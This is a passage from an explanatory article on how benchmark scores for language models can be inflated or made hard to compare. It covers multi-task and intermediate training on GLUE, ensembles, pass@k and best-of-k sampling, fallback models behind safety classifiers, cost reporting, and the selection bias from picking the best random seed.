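| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 7,000 | 87.1 | 80.7 | −6.4 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 8,500 | 52.1 | 48.5 | −3.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 67,000 | 93.5 | 93.1 | −0.4 |
| QNLI (finding answers) | 108,000 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 89.2 | 88.7 | −0.5 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 393,000 | 84.6 | 83.5 | −1.1 |

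With multi-task training, the overall GLUE score fell from 78.3 to 77.9. Someone who saw only that average would miss that the training had helped one task a great deal and harmed two others. Because the average barely changed, the multi-task model is still useful when storage is limited, since it replaces eight separate models.

Joint training does not always lower scores on small tasks, and later fine-tuning can reverse the losses. MT-DNN's joint training lowered the CoLA test score from BERT's 60.5 to 58.9, but a final round of fine-tuning on CoLA raised it to 62.5. On STS-B, MT-DNN beat BERT even before its final fine-tuning.

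An average can also hide the source of an improvement. Phang and colleagues raised BERT's GLUE score from 80.4 to 81.8, and RTE alone accounts for about 1.1 of those 1.4 points. CoLA's test score rose by 1.6 points in the same entry, although they had used no intermediate task for CoLA because doing so hurt performance on the validation set. They had also picked the best of 100 random restarts for each small task, which may explain the rise.

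### What deserves the credit

MT-DNN raised the GLUE score from BERT's 80.5 to 82.7. It differed from BERT in its output layers as well as its training data, so Liu, He and colleagues built a single-task control with MT-DNN's architecture but no joint training. They fine-tuned the control on each task separately. These are validation accuracies:

| Task | BERT | Single-task control | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|
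| RTE | 71.1 | 72.0 | 83.4 |
| QNLI (original version) | 90.5 | 96.1 | 97.4 |
| QQP | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| MNLI | 86.3 | 86.6 | 87.1 |

On RTE, the new output layer added 0.9 points, which amounts to two or three examples, and joint training added 11.4. Without the control, readers could not tell how much each contributed.

On QNLI, most of the gain came from changing the question. QNLI consists of pairs of a question and a sentence, and the model has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. BERT judged each pair separately. Liu, He and colleagues instead grouped the candidate sentences for each question and had the model rank them. If r(A) is the relevance score the model gives to candidate A, the probability that A contains the answer is

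P(A) = exp(r(A)) / Σ exp(r(A′)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates for that question. A model that judges pairs separately may accept two sentences or none. Ranking rules out both mistakes, because the program knows that exactly one candidate is right. The control's error rate was 3.9%, against BERT's 9.5%, without any training on other tasks.

A search tool could use the same method to choose among several candidates when one is known to contain the answer. The method would not help someone who has a single sentence and wants to know whether it answers a question. GLUE's organisers replaced the QNLI dataset in January 2019, and on the new version MT-DNN led BERT by only half a point, 92.9% to 92.4%.

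The control shows that MT-DNN's large gain on RTE did not come from its architecture. It doesn't show that joint training was necessary, because MT-DNN was also trained on about 950,000 labelled examples, compared with the control's 2,500. Phang and colleagues trained a BERT with an ordinary output layer on MNLI and then on RTE, and it scored 83.4% on RTE's validation set, the same as MT-DNN. The exact match is partly a coincidence, because the two teams' methods differed in other ways and Phang and colleagues reported the best of 20 restarts. But it suggests that most of the gain came from MNLI's labels and that an older, simpler model could use them about as well.

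A fair test of a new architecture or training objective gives the baseline the same labelled data, including the data from other tasks. It also includes a version of the new model trained on the target task alone, and reports the results for each task separately. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), a follow-up by MT-DNN's developers, added distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the output probabilities of other models. It kept the architecture, starting weights and datasets the same, so the improvement over the original MT-DNN could be credited to distillation.

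Training on several objectives can help even when none of them needs human labels. In *Multi-CLS BERT*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used "multi-task" to describe further pre-training with four such objectives. The model had to fill in hidden words, estimate how important each word is to its document, detect swapped sentences and recognise which passage follows another. BERT's average validation score on GLUE rose from 82.05 to 83.30, with standard errors below 0.1. On RTE, a task in both GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 72.1%.

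That gain could have come from training BERT for longer, so Chang and colleagues also continued its training on predicting hidden words alone. When they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples per GLUE task, the average score fell from 71.7 to 70.7 with hidden words alone and rose to 73.1 with all four objectives. The extra objectives probably helped, and extra labelled data can't explain the gain.

### A "single-task" entry that had trained on two tasks

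The labels on leaderboard entries can hide this kind of training. In July 2019, RoBERTa reached the top of GLUE with an average of 88.5. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) wrote in *RoBERTa* that their entry used only single-task fine-tuning, unlike many others. They explained in the next sentence that the models for RTE, STS-B and MRPC had started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, the sequential method that Phang and colleagues had introduced. "Single-task" was accurate in that each round of fine-tuning used one dataset, but the RTE models had learned from the labels of two datasets.

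RoBERTa led the next entry, XLNet, by only 0.1 points. Since GLUE averages nine tasks, a drop of about one point on RTE would have erased the lead. Liu, Ott and colleagues did not report what the entry would have scored without the MNLI stage. On RTE, their model scored 86.6% on the validation set when trained on RTE's own labels alone, and their entry scored 88.2% on the test set. The difference doesn't measure the effect of MNLI, because the test entry also combined several models and was scored on different questions.

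RoBERTa also treated QNLI as a ranking task for its leaderboard submission, as other leading entrants had done, but warned that this greatly simplifies the task and prevents a direct comparison with BERT. For the validation set, it reported ordinary classification on QNLI, along with results for every task from models trained only on that task's labels. In these validation results, RoBERTa beat BERT on every task for which both had results. Those comparisons are better evidence for its pre-training than its leaderboard position.

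### Specialised methods for joint training

From about 2018, researchers proposed new optimisers (procedures for adjusting a model's weights) for joint training, and most reported that these beat minimising the plain sum of the task losses. The comparisons used the same labelled data for both methods, but the baselines may have been poorly tuned, which would make the comparisons unfair.

Many of these optimisers try to resolve conflicts between tasks. For each task, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to affect that task's loss most. A well-known method called PCGrad checks whether two tasks' gradients, g₁ and g₂, point in partly opposite directions, so that their dot product is negative. If they do, it replaces g₁ with

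g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which removes the part of g₁ that works against g₂. Suppose g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and ‖g₂‖² is 2, so g₁ becomes (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). This is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it no longer affects the second task. PCGrad adjusts g₂ in the same way and adds the results.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several other methods with the plain sum, in which every task has a weight of 1. They used three image benchmarks, one with 40 tasks, and a set of simulated robot tasks. They tuned the methods in the same way and, for the image benchmarks, chose models on validation data before reporting test results, whereas several earlier papers had reported only validation results. None of the specialised methods consistently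 beat the plain sum, and they were often much slower because most need a separate gradient for each task. With 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

The plain sum had looked weak partly because models trained with it overfit sooner, which means they start to memorise the training examples. Kurin and colleagues found that the specialised methods delay overfitting, but so do standard measures such as penalising large weights or stopping training early. When those measures were also used with the plain sum, the specialised methods lost their advantage. Kurin and colleagues report that a review by Xin and colleagues from the same year reached a similar conclusion by tuning the weights wᵢ in the sum.

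The evidence that the methods perform exactly equally is weaker. Some image comparisons used only three runs per method, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed, and Kurin and colleagues accept that the plain sum may do worse in settings they didn't test. None of their benchmarks involved language. Still, a paper that proposes a new optimiser for joint training needs to show that the optimiser beats a plain sum with the same tuning budget.

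### Benchmark training sets in instruction data

General-purpose assistants also learn many tasks jointly, and the proportions of their instruction data determine how often they train on each task. They don't need a separate output layer for each task, because they answer every request in words. If the instruction data includes a benchmark's training set, the model has already trained on that benchmark's task, even if the evaluator gives it no examples and does no fine-tuning.

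MT-DNN is an early example of how large the advantage can be. Before its final round of fine-tuning, a single model trained on all of GLUE's training sets scored 79.1% on RTE's test set. BERT scored 70.1% even after fine-tuning on RTE. A comparison of the two as general language models would have mostly reflected MT-DNN's training on GLUE.

Fine-tuning every model on the target dataset, as Hardt proposed, may not fully remove this advantage. In Phang and colleagues' experiment, both versions of BERT trained on the same RTE examples, but the one that had also trained on MNLI scored ten points higher. Pretraining gives current models far more knowledge than it gave BERT, so they may gain less from a related dataset. But on a benchmark with little training data, a ranking after equal fine-tuning can still depend on which related tasks each developer included in earlier training.

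Fine-tuning every model on the same related data would address differences in their training mixtures, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for MMLU with multiple-choice questions from other tests. If a developer doesn't allow fine-tuning, outsiders depend on that developer to list the datasets in the mixture.

### When the transfer is what users want

A developer might reply that the gain is still real. Someone who wants to know whether one sentence implies another is better off with a model trained on MNLI, whatever the reason for its higher score. This is a good argument for releasing such a model, as long as users' tasks resemble the ones it was trained on.

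Liu, He and colleagues tested this on two datasets left out of MT-DNN's joint training. SciTail asks whether a sentence supports a scientific statement. With 23 labelled SciTail examples, BERT's validation accuracy was 51.2%, about the same as guessing, while MT-DNN's was 81.9%. With all 23,596 examples, BERT reached 94.3% and MT-DNN 95.7%. On SNLI, the other dataset, MT-DNN led by 30 points with 549 examples and by half a point with about 549,000. Each result is an average over five random samples of the training data. A hospital with a few dozen labelled sentence pairs could therefore benefit greatly from the released MT-DNN weights, but one with tens of thousands would see little difference.

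Both datasets closely resemble MNLI, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of tasks. Users whose task is unlike those in the mixture may get worse results. When Phang and colleagues limited CoLA to 1,000 training examples, BERT scored 54.0 without an intermediate task and 44.0 with MNLI as the intermediate task.

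## Ensembles and repeated sampling

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without improving any model, either by combining several models' answers to each question or by having one model answer each question several times. Both methods cost several times as much to run as one model answering once.

### Averaging and voting

An ensemble averages its models' outputs if they are numbers, such as a predicted rating or a probability for each label. If the outputs are answers, it can take a majority vote.

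Suppose that five models each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The vote is right whenever at least three models are right. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the probability is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The ensemble scores 83.7%, almost 14 points higher than each of its members. With enough models of this kind, the vote would be right nearly every time.

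Real ensembles gain much less, because models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same questions. If all five models get the same half of the questions right, get the same fifth wrong, and each have an independent two-in-three chance on the remaining 30%, each model still scores 70%. Voting helps only on that last group, where it raises accuracy from 67% to 79%. The ensemble scores 73.7%, a gain of under four points. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most models get wrong. If each of the five has an independent 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

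A formula describes the same limit for averages. Let the predictions of M models each have variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum is made up of M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M.

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging five models cuts the error variance from s² to 0.2s². If ρ is 0.6, five models cut it only to 0.68s², and a thousand would still leave about 0.6s². The first few models therefore bring most of the benefit, and adding a different kind of model usually helps more than adding another of the same kind. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the models make in the same direction.

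### GLUE entries and the Netflix Prize

Readers can easily confuse single-model and ensemble scores in RoBERTa's GLUE results, because the same table contains both. The upper half lists single models scored on the validation sets, with the median of five runs for RoBERTa. The leaderboard entries in the table are all ensembles. For RoBERTa's entry of July 2019, Liu and colleagues combined five to seven fine-tuned models for each of the nine tasks, or at least 45 models in total. The other three entries were also ensembles.

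The table doesn't list any system as both a single model and an ensemble on the same examples, so readers can't work out the effect of ensembling. On CoLA, the single RoBERTa model scored 68.0 on the validation set and the ensemble scored 67.8 on the test set. Ensembling may have added nothing, or it may have added two points on a test set that was harder than the validation set.

Liu and colleagues labelled both halves of the table clearly, but they gave an overall average only for the ensembles. Anyone who wanted one number for RoBERTa would have taken the ensembles' 88.5, even though someone who downloaded the model and fine-tuned it once got a single model. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, they avoided this problem by submitting a single model and comparing it with other single-model submissions. It scored 89.4 on the validation set and 89.8 on the test set.

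Netflix did not put the ensemble that won the Netflix Prize into service. In 2006 the company offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. It measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) gives Netflix's own account of what followed.

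After a year, the leading team had achieved an 8.43% improvement by combining 107 algorithms. Netflix looked at the two that performed best. Matrix factorisation had an error of 0.8914 on its own, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network, had an error of 0.8990. A weighted average of the two reduced the error to 0.88. The team had built the algorithms for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the algorithms could not adapt as members added new ratings. Netflix solved both problems and put the two algorithms into use.

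Adding the weaker algorithm helped because its errors differed slightly from those of the stronger one. If the average weighted the two about equally, the formula above implies a correlation of roughly 0.93 between their errors. The correlation is probably this high partly because people rate films inconsistently. No algorithm can predict that noise, so they all share the resulting error. Amatriain notes that the limit this noise sets on accuracy was fairly close to the prize threshold.

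The team that won the prize two years later had blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods and found that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". By then Netflix also cared less about predicting ratings and more about choosing which titles to show and in what order, so a lower error on the original task had become less valuable.

### Averaging weights instead of answers

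Weight averaging can give some of the benefit of an ensemble without the extra compute of running several models. A developer fine-tunes the same pre-trained model several times, with different settings or seeds, and then averages the corresponding weights. Researchers call the result a model soup, and it is the same size as each of the fine-tuned models.

For a model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the outputs. If one version computes 2x and another computes 4x, both methods give 3x. Neural networks are more complicated, and averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a useless model, because corresponding weights may have different functions in each. Fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model often stay similar enough for weight averaging to work.

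One bad run can still lower a model soup's score. Developers therefore often rank the fine-tuned models by validation score and add them to the soup one at a time, keeping each only if the soup's validation score does not fall. Because the validation set is used to choose the models, the final score has to come from the test set.

A model soup averages the weights of several training runs into one model that users can run, so its score belongs among the single-model results. Making a soup takes more training compute than a single run, as does keeping the best of several runs. A researcher who uses a soup to claim that a new architecture beats an old one should therefore make a soup of the old one from the same number of runs.

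### Several attempts by one model

A developer can hold a vote using repeated answers from a single current language model. The software that runs the model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Developers call making several attempts at once "parallel test-time computation". The same k attempts can produce three very different scores.

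Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Evaluators don't know p, so they usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Pass@k amounts to a claim that the model can produce a right answer within k attempts. That is useful to someone who can recognise a right answer, for example by running a proof checker, and safety testers use repeated attempts to find out whether a model can ever do something harmful. It is less useful to someone who would have to choose among k plausible answers.

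A majority vote over k attempts counts a question as correct only if the most common answer is right. The score describes a system that returns a single answer without outside help. The method requires answers that software can easily compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't work directly for essays or long programs.

In best-of-k, a second model scores the k attempts and the evaluator grades only the one with the highest score. The result therefore measures the two models together. Best-of-k would equal the single-attempt score on average if the second model chose at random, and pass@k if it always chose a correct attempt when there was one.

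If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, its pass@5 is 83%, but a majority vote over five attempts is right only 16% of the time. Best-of-5 accuracy could fall anywhere between 30% and 83%, provided the scoring model does no worse than chance. Readers can't tell which of these methods produced a score if the only description is a footnote reading "five attempts".

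In September 2026, OpenAI reported single-attempt and pass@4 scores for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 88% chance of success, only 0.02% of the tasks would remain unsolved after four attempts, instead of 0.8%. Repeated attempts by one model tend to fail on the same tasks, as different models do.

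### Single and parallel scores at product launches

Developers sometimes publish both a single-attempt score and a parallel score for the same model on the same benchmark. The table gives six such pairs, in per cent.

| Model and launch date | Benchmark | Single | Parallel | Parallel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.5 | 79.4 | Best of several attempts |
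| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.7 | 80.2 | Best of several attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 82.0 | Best of several attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8 | 91.9 | Four agents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | BrowseComp | 90.4 | 92.2 | Four agents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2 | 74.3 | Four agents |

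SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The model has to change a project's code, and hidden tests then check the change. According to the notes to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the parallel scores came from having the model make several attempts, discarding any that broke the project's visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Anthropic did not state the number of attempts, but it did state that the procedure used no information from the hidden tests. Choosing attempts by the hidden tests would have turned the score into pass@k.

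Anthropic followed the same procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose single-attempt score of 77.2% is an average over ten trials. Averaging makes a score more precise but, unlike choosing among attempts, doesn't tend to raise it. Anthropic also added an instruction to the prompt to use tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", and to write tests before starting on the problem.

These pairs show how much a mixed comparison can mislead. From Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the single-attempt score rose by 4.5 points and the parallel score by 1.8. Comparing the old model's single-attempt score with the new model's parallel score would give a gain of 9.3 points. The 1.8-point gain is about one standard error on 500 problems, so it may be partly due to chance.

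Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the Claude 4 presentation arguably misleading because it includes scores from a version that users could not access. This criticism seems right for the parallel scores, since a customer could make several attempts and run the visible tests but would not have Anthropic's scoring model. But the single-attempt scores appeared next to the parallel ones, so a careful reader could see the figure that applied to ordinary use.

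OpenAI sells the four-agent version of GPT-5.6 Sol as a setting called ultra. The agents divide the work and coordinate, rather than making four separate attempts for a judge to choose from. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), says ultra uses more tokens (the words or parts of words by which developers measure and bill a model's output) to get stronger and faster results.

OpenAI's table lists Sol and Sol Ultra in separate columns, but its text credits "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with Ultra's multi-agent score, a record 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The table compares this with a single-agent score of 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A month earlier, R&D World (2026) had published figures from Anthropic's documentation that also included a multi-agent score of 93.3% for Mythos 5. Sol scores higher when each system uses one agent (90.4% to 88.0%), but Mythos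 5 scores higher when each uses several (93.3% to 92.2%). The multi-agent comparison is rough because the two companies may have used different numbers of agents and different amounts of computation.

### Ranking models or ranking services

Some products combine models, though users may not expect an ensemble. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests. Anthropic tells users when this happens, and said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Such requests are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded the switch in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Fable 5 ranked first on the index with Opus 4.8's answers included.

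Evaluators disagreed about how to handle flagged requests. Anthropic's API returns a refusal to a flagged request unless the customer turns on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) used the fallback for its main results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* recounts that Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. This lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

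The lower GPQA score counts questions the new model never got to answer, and the higher one includes many answers by Opus 4.8, so neither measures the new model's knowledge of science. OpenAI later listed 94.1% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and 92.0% for Opus 4.8. Because these scores are so close, users lose little on this benchmark with the fallback turned on, though they lose a great deal without it.

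Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 did without Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When tasks that Opus 4.8 had partly or wholly done for Fable 5 were included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The first comparison is closer to a ranking of models, but it leaves out the subjects that the classifiers flag, where the ranking might differ.

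*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* argues that a score obtained by bypassing the safeguards would describe a version that the public cannot use. A score with the safeguards in place has a different weakness, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. The article concludes that evaluators should report both a model's peak score and the performance customers can rely on.

The same question arises when only one model is involved. An AI agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, manages its memory and controls when failed steps are retried. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) argues that agent benchmark scores measure the whole system, not the model alone. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie thinks such a large gap must come partly from differences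 in the harness, the budget, the scoring or the benchmark version. A harness that retries more often makes more attempts per question, even if the score has no label such as pass@k.

Leaderboards can reasonably rank services, since most people buy services. To do so, they need to list each service's components and settings and retest it when these change. They shouldn't credit the result to one model.

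Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gave both kinds of score for Claude Fable 5.1, which launched in September 2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the model scored 85.02% with fallback answers included and 79.03% with them counted as failures. Fallback models helped with 23 of the 267 tasks, and the difference between the scores implies that about 16 of those attempts succeeded. Readers can use both scores and the number of affected tasks to judge how much the other models contributed.

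### Equal samples and visible costs

Leaderboards that accept ensembles should list them separately from single models and show how many models or attempts were used for each answer. A model soup or a model trained to imitate an ensemble would count as a single model. If a system makes several attempts, its entry should also show how the final answer was chosen.

Two methods being compared should get the same number of attempts per question and the same way of choosing among them. Suppose a new method scores 75% with a vote over 16 attempts and the baseline scores 70% with one attempt. The new method might still win if the baseline also got a vote over 16, but without that result readers can't attribute the five-point gap to the method.

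Models given the same number of attempts can still differ greatly in cost, because some cost more per token or write much longer answers. On BrowseComp, OpenAI reported 84.36% for GPT-5.5 at a total cost of $33.27, and 84.04% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.33. A ranking by score alone would put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead, but most buyers would prefer Luna at one twenty-fifth of the cost, and a developer could spend some of the savings on extra attempts.

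Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has reported average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model in its index, dividing the totals for the whole index by the number of tasks. In July, it put the cost per task at $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5 with its fallback. Opus 5 was therefore about a quarter cheaper, and it scored slightly higher in the September ranking, with 63 to Fable 5's 62. Fable 5.1 ranked first with 66 but cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, so choosing between it and Opus 5 depends on how much the extra three points are worth to the buyer.

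A curve of score against cost is more informative than a single point, because most models now have adjustable reasoning effort. In a system card for GPT-5.6 (a technical report on the model's abilities and risks), OpenAI showed performance at several effort levels instead of one score. With curves for two systems, a reader can compare them at the same cost or find the cheapest setting that reaches a given accuracy.

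The choice of horizontal axis can change the conclusion. OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-5.6 plotted scores against time and showed that running several agents in parallel gave better results sooner. Four agents can finish sooner than one and still use more tokens in total, so running them in parallel may look worse on a chart of score against cost. OpenAI also cut Luna's price again after reporting the $1.33 figure. Publishing token counts next to dollar amounts lets readers recalculate the cost after a price change, although token counts don't measure how much computation each token took.

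## Picking the best random seed

A developer who has trained several models can also keep only the one with the highest score. If the runs differ only in their random seed, this raises the reported score without changing the method. The larger the real differences between runs are compared with the noise in their scores, the more of the increase would carry over to new questions.

### What a seed controls

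A random seed is the starting value from which a generator produces a fixed sequence of random numbers. In training, the seed controls the initial weights, the order of the examples, and random changes to the data, such as cropping or flipping images. Seeds 42 and 43 lead to unrelated sequences, so the seeds next to a good one are no more likely than others to be good.

Fixing one source of randomness does little to reduce the variation in scores. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on RTE with one seed for the initial weights of the output layer and another for the order of the examples. Validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points over all the runs, compared with an average of 6.6 among runs with the same initial weights and 6.7 among runs with the same data order. The output layer holds only 0.0006% of BERT's weights,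 and the rest started from the same pre-trained values in every run.

### The expected best of several runs

Suppose that the scores of a recipe's runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s. The best of N runs scores below a given value only if all N of them do. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single run scores less than x standard deviations above the mean. For the best of N independent runs, the probability is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times, or Φ(x)ᴺ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best score, and averaging x over that density gives its expected value:

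a(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of a single score and the integral runs over all values of x. On average, the best run scores a(N) · s above the mean. The value of a(N) is 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that avoids the integral and comes within about 0.01 of these values:

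a(N) ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴.

The first few extra runs raise the expected best score the most. Going from one run to five raises it by 1.16 standard deviations, while going from 20 to 100 raises it by only 0.64. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds, a researcher who tries ten seeds and reports the best will gain about 1.5 points on average.

Measurements on about 2,000 datasets fit this curve closely. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested random forests, which combine many decision trees built from random samples of the data, and scored them by AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect classifier). The best seed beat the average by 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. Dividing each gain by a(N) gives between 0.0103 and 0.0107, as expected if scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of about 0.01.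 Logistic regression, a simpler method whose training always reaches the same solution, gained nothing from extra seeds.

### How much of the gain is real

The score of run i is the recipe's average score plus two deviations, Gᵢ and Eᵢ. Gᵢ is the difference between this model's true accuracy and the average true accuracy of the recipe's models. Eᵢ is test-set noise, or this model's luck with the particular questions. If Gᵢ and Eᵢ are independent, with variances g² and e², the scores have variance g² + e².

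The noise term includes only luck that differs between runs. It excludes the luck of an unusually easy test set, which raises every run's score and doesn't change which run scores highest.

If a run scores d points above average, the part of d that one should expect to be real is

d · g² / (g² + e²).

The same fraction applies to the best of N runs. The apparent gain is a(N) · √(g² + e²), and on new questions it shrinks to a(N) · g² / √(g² + e²). For example, suppose true accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and test-set noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.2 points, and the best of ten runs scores about 3.4 points above average. On new questions, a fifth of that gain remains, or 0.7 points.

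Researchers can estimate the fraction by splitting a test set into two random halves. A run's luck on one half is independent of its luck on the other, so only real differences between runs make the two scores correlate. Across many runs, the correlation between the halves equals g² / (g² + e²), where e² is now the noise on half the questions. The fraction depends on how many questions the developer uses to choose a run, because doubling them halves e² and leaves g² unchanged.

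### 2,100 runs of BERT

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 625 times on each of three small GLUE tasks and 225 times on SST-2, the larger set of film reviews. They tried every combination of 25 seeds for the initial weights and 25 for the data order (15 of each for SST-2) and changed nothing else. The table compares their best runs with two earlier published results for the same model, and with RoBERTa.

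| Task | Runs | Earlier BERT results | Best BERT run | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 625 | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| CoLA | 625 | 62.1 and 60.6 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| MRPC | 625 | 90.7 and 88.0 | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| SST-2 | 225 | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.4 |

On RTE, the best run answered 214 of the 277 validation questions correctly, about 20 more than the earlier results. The choice of seed alone therefore raised accuracy by seven points, which would have looked like a substantial advance in 2019. On MRPC, the best of 625 BERT runs even beat RoBERTa, whose score was the median of five runs.

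All these scores come from the same validation examples that Dodge and colleagues used to choose the best run. They gave no test scores for the winning runs, so their results do not show how much of the seven points would remain on test data. They also found that checking a run ten times per pass over the data, rather than once at the end, raised the expected best score further, since each check is another chance for a lucky result.

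Some of the variation was certainly real. On the three small tasks, some runs failed and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer. A model from a failed run will do badly on any set of questions, so trying a second seed after a failure is sensible. The normal formula is only a rough guide here because the scores fall into two clusters.

There is also some evidence that particular initial weights are better than others. Seed 12 for the initial weights had the best average on RTE and CoLA, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST-2. The four tasks use different validation examples, so seed 12 probably didn't do well just by luck with the questions. Dodge and colleagues also compared the best seed on each task with the worst and found a significant difference every time. This is less convincing, because they picked the two seeds by their scores. Even if 25 seeds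 were equally good, the gap between the best and the worst would typically look significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.) On RTE, the p-value was 0.0003 for initial weights, which is well below 0.01, and 0.003 for data order, which is not far below it.

Because failing runs were often recognisable early, the team could save computation by starting many runs and stopping the worst. On MRPC, the best plan they found for using the computation of 20 full runs was to start 41, train each for 30% of the usual time and finish the 11 most promising. This finds a high validation score with less computation, but it does not reduce the selection bias in that score.

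### Lucky seeds on image benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, with 10,000 test images. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier on it with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would give a range of about 1.8 points over 10,000 runs, and the actual range was 1.82. The large number of seeds tried is therefore enough to explain how far the best and worst scores were from the mean.

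Longer training did not remove the variation between seeds. In 500 longer runs, accuracy stopped improving after about 25 passes over the data, but the standard deviation across seeds stayed at 0.20 points until the end. On ImageNet, Picard fine-tuned three pre-trained models with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation was only about 0.1 points, but the best and worst seeds were almost half a point apart, a difference the field regarded as publishable.

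Picard inferred from the stable spread that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. But the spread would also be stable if all the models were equally good and got different test images right. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a similar CIFAR-10 classifier to separate the two explanations, repeating the training 60,000 times at each of four lengths, from no training to 64 passes over the data.

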